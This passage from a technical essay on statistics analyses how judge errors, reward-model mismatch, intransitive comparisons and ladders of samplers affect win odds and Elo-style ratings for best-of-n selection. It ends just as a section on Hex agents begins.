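| Ceiling | 99 | 19 | 4 |

The errors matter well before the odds reach the ceiling. With a 1% error rate, a player whose true odds are 99 to 1 has observed odds of half that, so the noise lowers the observed log-odds by one bit.

A sampler that returns the worst outcome in 5% of runs also has win odds of at most 19 to 1, so we can't tell from the win rate alone whether the judge or the sampler is unreliable. We can measure the judge's error rate e separately, on pairs whose order we already know, and then recover the true win probability from the observed win rate w′ as (w′ − e)/(1 − 2e).

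This correction is unreliable when the true odds are high. With a 5% error rate, the best of 100 wins 94.1% of its matches, which corrects to odds of 100 to 1. Over 1,000 matches, the standard error of that win rate is about 0.75 percentage points. A win rate one standard error lower gives corrected odds of about 54 to 1, and one standard error higher gives about 600 to 1. The correction is also sensitive to the assumed error rate, e. With the same 94.1% win rate, assuming an error rate of 4% gives odds of 48 to 1, and assuming 6% gives a win probability above 100%.

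It is better to reduce the errors, for example by taking the majority of three independent verdicts. If each verdict is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, which raises the ceiling on the odds from 19:1 to 137:1. This doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake about the same pair every time.

### Errors that depend on the gap

Most judges probably make fewer mistakes when one outcome is much better than the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models this kind of noise with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge prefers the worse of two outcomes with probability 1/(1 + e^(g/β)), where g is the gap between their scores and β sets the amount of noise.

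Suppose the scores are normally distributed and β equals their standard deviation. The judge then gets about 27% of verdicts wrong when comparing two fresh draws. A constant error rate of 27% would limit the odds to 2.6 to 1, but with this judge the best of 100 has odds of about 8 to 1 and the best of 10,000 about 29 to 1. The odds have no ceiling because the best score keeps rising with n, but it rises slowly, so for large n the log-odds grow only in proportion to the square root of ln n. The odds also depend on the shape of the score distribution, which doesn't matter when verdicts depend only on the order of the scores.

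Noise does less damage during selection because the selector can average over many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues study a selector who compares every pair of candidates once and keeps the one with the most wins. They show that, with normally distributed scores and Bradley–Terry noise, the expected gap between the kept candidate's score and the highest score shrinks to zero as the number of candidates grows.

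A constant error rate hurts this selector more. Near the top, neighboring candidates differ in their expected share of wins by about 1/n, while chance moves each share by about 1/√n. The selector therefore can't reliably tell the best √n or so candidates apart, and the log-odds grow only about half as fast as ln n. They still grow without bound if the judge of the final match makes no errors.

### Selecting by one score and judging by another

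A judge with different standards from the selector's will disagree with it consistently, so repeating the match won't help. Let Q(u) be the probability that an outcome at quantile u on the selector's score beats a fresh draw according to the judge. Selection works as before, so the kept outcome's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹ and the win probability is

$$w = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate the kept outcome's average on a second score. If the two scores rank outcomes identically, Q(u) = u and the integral is n/(n + 1). Otherwise, the result for large n depends almost entirely on Q near u = 1. The best of 100 comes from the top 1% of the selector's distribution in 63% of runs, so the judge's scores for that 1% affect the average more than its scores for the other 99%.

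The simplest case to work out is when the selector's and judge's scores are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation c. If the selector gives an outcome a score of s, the judge's score is cs plus independent noise with variance 1 − c². The mean of the highest of n selector scores is at most √(2 ln n), and the gap vanishes as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical fact to analyze best-of-n.

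The player's judged score is therefore about c√(2 ln n) plus the noise. The player loses if the opponent's judged score minus that noise exceeds c√(2 ln n). The difference is normal with variance 1 + (1 − c²) = 2 − c². A normal variable with mean 0 and variance v exceeds a large value t with probability roughly e^(−t²/(2v)), ignoring factors that change more slowly. Substituting gives

$$1-w \approx \exp\left(-\frac{2c^2\ln n}{2(2-c^2)}\right) = n^{-c^2/(2-c^2)},$$

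so to leading order the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} \approx \frac{c^2}{2-c^2}\,\ln n.$$

The table compares this growth rate with the actual odds, computed by numerical integration. The second column shows how often the two scores rank a pair of fresh draws differently.

| Correlation | Disagreement | Log-odds per unit of ln n | Odds, best of 100 | Odds, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
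| 1 | 0% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.96 | 90 | 7,600 |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 0.68 | 39 | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.14 | 4.7 | 12.5 |

With a correlation of 0.9, increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the odds by 26 instead of 100. With a correlation of 0.5, it multiplies them by less than 3. The log-odds approach their limiting growth rate slowly as n becomes very large. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, they grow by an average of 0.71 per unit of ln n for a correlation of 0.9, and by 0.21 for a correlation of 0.5.

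These log-odds understate the typical rarity of the kept outcome on both scores. With a correlation of c = 0.9, the best of 10,000 has an expected rarity of 9.8 nats on the selector's score and about 8.4 on the judge's, but its log-odds are only 6.9. The gap between expected rarity and log-odds approaches 0.58 nats when the same score is used to select and judge, but here it keeps growing with n. The kept outcome's judged score is typically about c√(2 ln n), so its rarity on the judge's score grows as c² ln n. For this correlation, that is 0.81 ln n, while the log-odds grow as 0.68 ln n.

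The probability of losing still equals the mean rank on the judge's score, since that holds for any sampler. But the mean rank comes mostly from runs in which the kept outcome gets a bad score from the judge, so it describes a typical run poorly. The win rate alone is not enough to work out how many draws the player took or how rare the result usually is on the judge's score.

### When the errors have heavier tails

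The Gaussian formula implies that more draws always help if the correlation is positive. This depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues suppose that the selector's score is the true score, which has a limited range, plus an independent error. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines what happens as n grows:

- With normal errors, the kept outcome's average true score approaches the maximum.
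- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls off exponentially with their size, it levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, it eventually returns to the average of a single draw.

An extreme selector score can come from an excellent outcome or from a large error. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so improbable that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error is a much more likely explanation than a slightly better outcome, so the highest score is almost no evidence of quality and the win odds return to 1 to 1.

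For example, suppose the judge's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the selector's score is the judge's score plus a Laplace error with scale 0.1. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.9. As n grows, the kept outcome's distribution approaches the reference tilted by e^(10u), where u is the judge's quantile. Tilts of this form give the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, and this one has a win probability of 90%. So the odds can't exceed 9 to 1, whereas with normal errors of the same variance they would grow without limit.

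A limited number of draws can make it hard to tell which case applies. Gui, Shao and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 draws and Student's t errors, which have heavier tails with fewer degrees of freedom. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, performance peaked and then fell at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, even though their theorem predicts it will eventually fall.

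Selection can also do worse than a random draw when errors are larger for poor outcomes, even if the errors are normally distributed, because the highest-scoring outcomes are then mostly poor ones with large errors. In one simulation of this kind, more draws eventually made the result worse even though the selector's rank accuracy was 0.83.

Failures of this sort seem to be uncommon in practice. Across several kinds of task and several learned reward models, Gui, Shao and colleagues found few cases on public data, all in code generation. They found another in a controlled test where a reward model was given the answers to math problems without the questions. There, the share of correct answers peaked at four draws and had fallen by about six percentage points by 256 draws.

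### Disagreement on ordinary pairs

Checking how often the selector and the judge disagree about two fresh draws can help rule out such failures when n is small. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that if this disagreement rate is ε, the mismatch changes the win probability of best-of-n by at most nε, because best-of-n makes no outcome more than n times as likely as it was under the reference sampler. If the disagreement rate is 2%, this bound reaches 1 at 50 draws and is no longer informative.

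The scores can diverge badly by then. Suppose the judge agrees with the selector except that it ranks the selector's top 1% of outcomes below all the others. They disagree on only 2% of pairs of fresh draws. The best of ten has odds of 4.7 to 1, but the best of 100 has odds of 0.58 to 1, and the best of 1,000 has odds of about 1 to 110. The jointly normal scores with a correlation of 0.9 disagree on seven times as many pairs of fresh draws, yet the best of 100 has odds of 39 to 1.

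As a remedy, the same paper proposes choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates. In this example, picking from the top tenth of a very large sample wins 86% of the time, for odds of 6.1 to 1, and taking more draws doesn't reduce the odds. But we have to choose the fraction well, because picking from the top 1% would almost always lose.

### Comparisons that follow no score

Some comparisons can't come from any score. In a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, outcomes are drawn uniformly from a circle, and each outcome beats those on the half of the circle that follows it clockwise.

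Every outcome beats a fresh draw exactly half the time. A sampler's win probability is the average of these probabilities over the outcomes it returns, so it is also 1/2, and its log-odds are zero. This holds for any selection rule, however far the sampler moves from the reference distribution.

The counting proof fails on the circle because there may be no best draw. Some draw among n beats all the others only if the others all lie in the half circle after it, which happens with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 75% for three draws and about 2% for ten. The opponent's draw beats ten given draws with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, instead of 1 in 11, because beating nine draws doesn't change the chance of beating the tenth.

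Even when comparisons are cyclic, each outcome has a probability of beating a fresh draw from a fixed reference sampler. If a score decides every comparison, this probability is one minus the share of the sampler's outcomes that are better. With cycles, an outcome can lose to many others even though none of them is better overall.

For example, suppose an ordinary score decides a fixed, randomly chosen half of all pairs, and positions on a circle, unrelated to the score, decide the rest. An outcome at quantile u on the score beats a fresh draw with probability 1/4 + u/2. The outcome with the highest score wins only 75% of its matches, although no other outcome has a higher win probability. Treating its 25% loss rate as a rank would imply that a quarter of all outcomes were better.

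The best of 100 draws by this score has odds of 2.9 to 1, and the odds can't exceed 3 to 1. We would see the same odds if the score decided every match but the judge made random errors 25% of the time. Repeating a match between the same two outcomes distinguishes the cases, because the verdict will sometimes change if the errors are random but not if the verdicts are cyclic.

Cycles also make the ranking of outcomes depend on the reference sampler. Suppose the reference plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Counting ties as half a win, paper wins 62.5% of the time, rock 50% and scissors 37.5%. If the reference plays paper half the time instead, scissors becomes the best choice and rock the worst. When a single score decides every comparison, changing the reference sampler can change how rare an outcome is but can't rank a worse outcome above a better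 one.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a related result about scores fitted to preferences. If no Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution that produced the responses. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove the equivalent for Elo ratings, which in that case depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If A and C each play only B, A's rating settles 382 points above C's, even though C usually beats A. If A and B instead each play only C, B has the highest rating.

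### Separating transitive and cyclic parts

Most real comparisons are probably partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split the log-odds between players into these two parts. Each player's rating is the average of its log-odds against all players, including zero against itself. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

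Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The ratings are 0.327 for A, 0 for B and −0.327 for C. They predict that A beats C 66% of the time, but A wins only 40% of the time. The actual log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A are each 1.059 nats higher than the ratings predict. Elo ratings can reproduce every win probability only if the log-odds around every triple of players add up to zero.

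Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo ratings with their own method on a cycle that earlier researchers had observed among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network beat one that used its policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Adding a simple cyclic term, fitted to eight programs, gave the right favorite in all three and reduced the overall error in the win probabilities from 0.85 to 0.35.

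*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) notes that the same split applies to other measures of advantage, including the win probability minus a half. A player's rating is then its win probability against a player drawn from a uniform reference sampler, minus a half, so an average player has a rating of zero.

A nonzero cyclic part doesn't prove that there are cycles. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the advantages of A over B, B over C and C over A are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. These don't add up to zero, so the cyclic part is nonzero even though the three are perfectly ordered.

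Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, try to avoid this problem with a different decomposition. They build on the disc game, which *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) uses as an example of cyclic play. In their version, each player i is a point (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the plane, and its log-odds against player j are uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If the points surround the origin, the game is cyclic, much like the circle of outcomes. If they all lie to one side of it, the game is transitive, and we can write the log-odds as

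$$v_i v_j (s_i - s_j),$$

where s is a player's strength and v is its consistency. A consistent player beats weaker players more reliably and also loses to stronger ones more reliably.

Bertrand and colleagues show that any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) extends this kind of decomposition from tables to functions, so it also covers a continuous range of players or outcomes.

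They applied the method to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Chess came out as fully transitive when they included only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even when they required more than 200 games per pair, but they still class both games as transitive.

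The minimum number of games matters because chance alone can produce an apparent cycle. If three equally good players have played 80 games per pair, the measured log-odds around the triple typically sum to about 0.4 nats above or below zero. The chess result covers only strong players who often play each other, so it doesn't show that chess is equally transitive among beginners.

Even the disc decomposition can misclassify a game. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct a transitive game that the decomposition splits into two cyclic components. They argue that a cycle depends only on who usually beats whom, so a method should get the favorites right before trying to match the win probabilities. One of their solutions shrinks the differences between large and small advantages before calculating Elo ratings. With enough shrinking, the ratings correctly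 order the players in any transitive game with no even matches.

They also trained a neural network to find the transitive and cyclic parts and tested how often each method identified the favorite in games between computer players.

| Game | Elo | Disc decomposition | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Hex, size 3 | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 86% | 92% | 95% |
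| Go, size 4 | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Blotto | 77% | 95% | 95% |

Elo does worst on Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, and Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, where cycles are common. The other two methods fit several numbers per player instead of one, so some of their advantage is unsurprising. Even so, in every game in the table, a single rating per player identifies the favorite in more than three quarters of pairings.

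In a sample of 20 AlphaStar players, Vadori and Savani found seven at the top in a strict order, then twelve in one large cycle, then one who lost to everyone. Their method gives the twelve players in the cycle the same rating. These players' win rates against a random member of this group could still differ, but they would depend on how often each opponent appeared, and a different mix could reverse the order.

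## Adding log-odds along a ladder of samplers

A direct match against the reference sampler takes about as many samples as estimating a rank by blind sampling, because at odds of n to 1 the stronger player loses only about once in n + 1 comparisons. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give the number of draws needed to estimate a small probability p with relative error ε as (1 − p)/(ε²p). If the odds are about a million to one, measuring them to within 10% therefore takes about a hundred million comparisons.

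A *ladder* is a sequence of samplers in which each one is compared only with the one below it. Suppose the rungs are the best of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 draws. Each rung beats the one below with odds of 2 to 1, so it still loses a third of the time. If we can add the log-odds, the twenty steps total 20 ln 2 = 13.86 nats.

With N comparisons at a win probability of w, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(N w(1 − w)), which is 0.067 nats for 1,000 comparisons at odds of 2 to 1. Errors on different steps are independent, so the standard error of the total over 20 steps is √20 times as large, or 0.30 nats. The whole ladder takes 20,000 comparisons, while a direct match between top and bottom would need about 11.7 million for the same precision.

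For a fixed number of comparisons, the standard error is smallest when each step has odds of about 11 to 1, so doublings aren't the most efficient steps. Six steps of about 10 to 1 would add up to the same total log-odds with a standard error of 0.15 nats, again using 20,000 comparisons.

A ladder is also less sensitive to random errors by the judge. If the judge reverses 1% of verdicts, the log-odds in a direct match can't exceed 4.6 nats, however good the top sampler is. On the ladder of doublings, the same judge lowers each step by only 0.015 nats, and the total falls from 13.86 to 13.56.

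A ladder reduces the number of comparisons but not the number of draws. If the rungs are best-of-n samplers, every comparison near the top requires more than a million draws, and the full ladder uses about three billion. Ladders are useful when the better samplers find good outcomes with less computation than drawing many samples and keeping the best. But then we can't assume that they behave like best-of-n samplers, and the sum of the log-odds may be wrong.

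### When the log-odds add

The best of m draws beats the best of n others with odds of m to n, so its log-odds are ln m − ln n. When we add the log-odds for each step of a ladder, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the log-odds of the top sampler against the bottom one. The sum is exact for any number of steps of any size.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the general condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that the odds of A against C should equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. They show that this condition is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds are ratios of strengths. If the model holds, so does the condition, because B's strength cancels in the product. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can define each sampler's strength as its odds against the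 reference, and the odds between any two samplers are then the ratio of their strengths.

Equivalently, if each pair among A, B and C plays one match, the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as likely as the three opposite results. Such cycles can still occur by chance, in either direction.

Log-odds add for best-of-n samplers, but they also add for fractional exponents and for exponentially distributed scores with different means. If the reference's scores have mean 1 and another sampler's have mean 1,000, the second sampler wins with odds of exactly 1,000 to 1 (log-odds of 6.9), as the best of 1,000 draws would. But its expected rarity is 1,000 nats, compared with about 7.5 for the best of 1,000. So even a ladder that gives the correct log-odds measures only the mean rank.

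### Ladders that give the wrong total

Log-odds can fail to add even when all the samplers share one score, their draws are independent and no scores tie. Consider threshold selectors that accept the top half of the reference distribution, then the top quarter, the top eighth and so on. When two adjacent selectors are compared, the lower one's outcome falls below the upper one's threshold half the time and loses. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win. Each step therefore has a win probability of 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1.

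The log-odds of ten steps add up to 10 log₂ 3 = 15.8 bits. The top selector accepts one outcome in 1,024, so its threshold has a rarity of 10 bits, and its log-odds in a direct match against the reference are 11 bits. On the Elo scale, the ladder gives 1,908 points and the direct match gives 1,324.

The log-odds of a threshold selector exceed the rarity of its threshold by up to one bit. A direct match includes this excess once, but the ladder adds 0.585 bits of it at every step. Smaller steps add more excess overall. The table shows the total for different ladders that end at the same selector.

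| Number of steps | Odds at each step | Total log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 63 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 19.4 |

The total approaches 20 bits as the steps shrink. Rejecting the worst 1% of a selector's outcomes raises the rarity of its threshold by 0.01 nats but gives the new version log-odds of 0.02 nats against the old one, so adding log-odds over many tiny steps gives about twice the total rarity. A developer who compares each small improvement with the previous version could therefore get a very different total from one who compares only major releases.

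The sum of the step log-odds can also be too low. Suppose the reference's scores are normally distributed and each rung adds 0.61 standard deviations to every score, the gap that gives odds of 2 to 1 in Knaub's example. The log-odds of twenty steps again add up to 13.86 nats, but the direct log-odds are about 40 nats. The next table compares this ladder with the ladder of doublings and with a ladder of threshold selectors, each of which accepts the top two thirds of what the one below accepts. All three ladders have odds of exactly 2 to 1 at every step.

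| Rungs apart | Best-of-n (nats) | Threshold selection (nats) | Shifted normal scores (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2.21 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 13.86 | 8.80 | 40.2 |

Matches between rungs that aren't neighbors can check whether the log-odds add, but skipping only a few rungs is a weak test. Two rungs apart, the shifted normal scores give odds of 4.14 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, a difference too small to detect reliably with 1,000 comparisons. Four rungs apart, the odds are 22.6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and 1,000 comparisons would be only just enough to detect the difference. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth remark that the Bradley–Terry model and its main rival, which assumes normal scores, usually give very similar results when fitted to data. That is true for players who are close together, but over twenty rungs the two models' log-odds differ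 by a factor of nearly three.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth describe a 1983 argument by Jech for multiplying the odds even without a model. If teams A and C have each played B but not each other, Jech counts A as having beaten C when A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner when both results are reversed, and ignores all other combinations. The ratio of A's wins to its losses is then exactly the product of the two odds. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and his coauthors find a little bold. The rule is a reasonable definition of indirect odds, but we can't rely on it to predict the odds in a direct match. With the halving selectors, it gives odds of 9 to 1 over two steps, but a direct match gives 7 to 1.

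In the extreme case, the samplers are deterministic. If each rung always returns its own fixed outcome, slightly better than the one below, the upper rung wins every match and the log-odds are infinite. This happens even if the outcomes rank at 50% and 49%, which give almost identical odds against the reference. A common fix for a record with no losses is to add half a win and half a loss. This gives log-odds of 7.6 nats after 1,000 straight wins and 14.5 after a million. The estimate then depends on the number of matches and doesn't measure how far apart the samplers are.

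### Ladders that return to their start

The total can be positive even when the top and bottom samplers are the same. The statistician Bradley Efron invented four dice that show this, and Martin Gardner made them famous in his mathematics column in 1970. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2016), in *Intransitive Dice*, list their faces:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | two 0s and four 4s |
| B | six 3s |
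| C | four 2s and two 6s |
| D | three 1s and three 5s |

A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, which happens 2/3 of the time. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, which also happens 2/3 of the time. C beats D if C rolls a 6, or if C rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1, so its win probability is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. D beats A if D rolls a 5, or if D rolls a 1 and A rolls a 0, so its win probability is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

If a ladder starts at A and climbs to D, C, B and back to A, each step has odds of 2 to 1 and adds one bit. The steps add up to 4 bits, but A has even odds against itself. Five laps produce twenty such steps, the same record as the ladder that ended at the best of a million draws.

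With these dice, a higher roll always beats a lower one, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the outcomes themselves form a cycle. The dice form a cycle only when we compare their distributions, because each die either wins often by small margins and loses less often by large ones, or the reverse.

Comparing every die with the same reference removes the cycle because it gives each die a single number. Suppose the reference picks one of the four dice at random and rolls it. Counting ties as half a win, C wins 51.4% of its matches, B and D win 50%, and A wins 48.6%. Every die's log-odds are within 0.06 nats of zero, although each step of the ladder was 0.69 nats. The order still depends on the reference, since C ranks above A when the reference is die D but below A when it is die B.

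Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła discovered the effect before anyone had described it with dice. According to Conrey and colleagues, their short note of 1959 showed that there are independent random quantities X, Y and Z for which X probably exceeds Y, Y probably exceeds Z, and Z probably exceeds X. Later work established how strong such a cycle can be. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the largest win probability that every step in a cycle of m samplers can have:

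$$1 - \frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\big(\pi/(m+2)\big)}.$$

The highest win probability that every step of a cycle can have at once is 0.618 for three samplers, or odds of 1.62 to 1. It is 2/3 for four, which Efron's dice achieve. As the cycle gets longer, it approaches 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1. A ladder therefore can't return to its start if every step has odds of at least 3 to 1, assuming a shared score, independent draws and no ties.

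That guarantee is much weaker than additivity. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand also state Trybuła's exact condition for three samplers. It implies that if each sampler beats the one below it with odds of 3 to 1, the top sampler must beat the bottom one with odds of at least 9 to 7, whereas adding the log-odds would give 9 to 1.

When each sampler beats the previous one by only a small margin, the last may not beat the first. Suppose sampler A always scores 5, sampler B scores 9 in 55% of runs and 1 in the rest, and sampler C scores 10 in two runs out of eleven and 2 in the rest. B beats A 55% of the time, and C beats B equally often, but A beats C in nine matches out of eleven, or 82%. Trybuła's condition shows that this is the worst possible result of two 55% steps.

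This can happen without ties. *A Central Limit Theorem for Intransitive Dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) shows that cycles of any length can be made from fair dice with no repeated numbers, provided each die has at least three faces. In one example from Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, the first die has faces 1, 5, 9, the second has 2, 6, 7, and the third has 3, 4, 8. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each with probability 5/9.

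How often cycles occur depends on how similar the samplers are. Conrey and colleagues studied six-sided dice with faces from 1 to 6 that add up to 21, like an ordinary die. Among ordered triples in which A beats B and B beats C, A beats C in 1,756 cases, loses in 1,731 and ties in 930. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C therefore gives almost no information about whether A beats C. They conjectured that as the number of faces grows, the proportion of random sets of three such dice that form a cycle approaches a quarter. Coelho and colleagues report that a collaborative Polymath project later proved this.

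Fixing the total makes the dice almost equal in strength. When Conrey and colleagues dropped that requirement, only three of 1,000 random triples of 50-sided dice formed a cycle. Coelho and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle goes to zero for many kinds of dice with independent random faces. Cycles are thus a greater risk among nearly equal samplers, such as successive versions of the same program, than among samplers of very different quality.

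Equal averages also arise in less artificial settings. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤ^d* (Kisielewicz, 2026) scores a tiling of space by the number of cubes that fit inside a randomly shifted window. Every tiling has the same average score, but in four dimensions three tilings form a cycle in which each beats the next more than half the time.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

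People might mean three things when they call a game transitive. *Transitive comparison of outcomes* means that if one outcome beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. This holds when outcomes have a single score and the judge is accurate. *Transitive comparison of samplers* means the same for samplers, where one sampler beats another if it wins more than half the time. *Additive log-odds* means that the log-odds of A against C equal those of A against B plus those of B against C.

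If log-odds add, comparison of samplers is transitive, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive. The converse is false, since the halving selectors are consistently ordered but their log-odds don't add. Efron's dice show that transitive comparison of outcomes guarantees neither additive log-odds nor transitive comparison of samplers.

Bertrand and colleagues use a three-player game to show how far log-odds can be from additive even when the players have a consistent order. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, slightly above 1/2, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, close to 1. Player 1 therefore ranks first and player 3 last.

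Suppose γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95. On a ladder from player 3 to player 2 to player 1, the odds are 19 to 1 at the first step and 1.22 to 1 at the second, which multiply to 23 to 1. But player 1's actual odds against player 3 are only 1.22 to 1. Samplers with a shared score can easily produce these results, for example if player 1 returns an outstanding outcome 55% of the time and fails completely otherwise, while the other two always return something in between.

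Elo ratings fitted to all three pairings also put players 1 and 2 in the wrong order. If every pair plays equally often, a player with more total wins gets a higher rating. Player 1 wins an average of 1.10 matches per round, and player 2 wins 1.40 because it beats player 3 so often. The fitted ratings put player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predict that player 2 wins 61% of their matches, although it wins only 45%. More matches would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the order.

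### Multiplying conditional fractions

If we want to know the rank of an outcome, there is a way to climb in small steps without assuming that log-odds add. The probability of reaching a high threshold is the probability of reaching a lower one, multiplied by the share of outcomes above the lower threshold that also reach the higher one. With several thresholds,

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}),$$

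where Fₖ is the event that a reference draw reaches threshold k. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs no model of how the samplers compare.

On the ladder of halving selectors, we would draw outcomes from each selector and count how many clear the next threshold. Half do at every step, and over ten steps these fractions multiply to 1/1,024, which gives the correct rarity of 10 bits. Matches between the same selectors gave 15.8 bits because they also count the upper selector's wins over outcomes that have already cleared its threshold.

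Engineers use this idea to estimate the probability that a building or bridge fails. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains that testing whether one random set of loads and material properties causes failure can require a slow computer simulation. Estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% would take a million of them. *Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for this problem, works roughly as follows:

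- Take a moderate number of draws from the reference distribution and sort them by score. Here a high score means being close to failure.
- Set the first threshold so that a fixed share of the draws, often 10%, lies above it.
- Starting from the draws that passed, generate new ones from the part of the reference distribution above the threshold.
- Set the next threshold in the same way, and continue until the thresholds reach the target.

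Statisticians also call the method adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains that the variance is lowest when the conditional probabilities are as equal as possible. Choosing thresholds from the draws makes these probabilities roughly equal, so no one needs to know the right thresholds in advance.

*Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) studies a version with no fixed thresholds. We take one draw, replace it with a random reference outcome that scores higher, and repeat until the outcome reaches the target. Each new rank is uniform between zero and the previous rank, so each draw adds an exponentially distributed amount to the rarity, with a mean of 1 nat. The number of redraws needed to reach a target of rank p therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean ln(1/p).

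The average number of redraws is therefore exactly the target's rarity in nats. A target of rank one in a million takes about 14 redraws on average, instead of about a million blind draws. One run gives only a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 3.7 nats. For a target of rank 2⁻²⁰, averaging 154 runs reduces the standard error to 0.30 nats, the same as for the ladder of doublings, and takes only about 2,100 redraws in total.

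These figures assume that we can draw directly from the reference distribution above any score. Bréhier and colleagues prove that a broad class of these methods gives unbiased estimates of the probability under this assumption, but call it a severe limitation in practice. The usual substitute is a Markov chain. We start from an outcome that already scores high enough, make a small random change, and accept or reject the result in a way that preserves the reference distribution, always rejecting anything below the current score. After enough changes, the outcome is nearly independent of where it started. Walter uses 20 changes per redraw, which raises the total in our example to about 43,000 score evaluations, compared with about 11.7 million for blind sampling.

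Sometimes we can sample directly above the current score. Bréhier and colleagues give the example of a particle moving randomly along a line, where the score is the furthest point it reaches before some stopping condition is met. To sample only paths that get beyond the current score, we can restart the particle from the point that set that score.

Splitting therefore requires much more access than a match does. We must be able to modify outcomes or restart the process that generates them, know enough about the reference distribution to keep sampling from it correctly, and check the score at every step. An engineer with a numerical model of a bridge can do all of this, but someone who has only the match records of two chess programs can't do any of it.

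The Markov chain can also get stuck. Suppose the highest-scoring bridges are all suspension bridges, but every design that survived the early rounds is an arch. Small changes may never turn an arch into a suspension bridge, so the method would miss most of the good designs and overestimate the target's rarity. Running the chain from many starting designs reduces this risk, but only if some of them can reach each group of good designs.

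The result also applies to only one target at a time. To find a sampler's log-odds against the reference, we would have to estimate the ranks of many of its outcomes and average them. That takes more work than a match, but it shows how the ranks vary from run to run, so we can distinguish a sampler that occasionally fails from one that is consistently mediocre.

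## Measured cases: Hex agents and task length

When the best of m draws plays the best of n, the odds that the first wins are m to n. Researchers have compared this formula with the results of Hex games between programs trained with different amounts of computing power, and with AI models' success rates on tasks of different lengths. The formula comes fairly close in both cases, but other mechanisms can produce the same numbers without selecting the best of several draws.

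### Ratings and computing power in Hex

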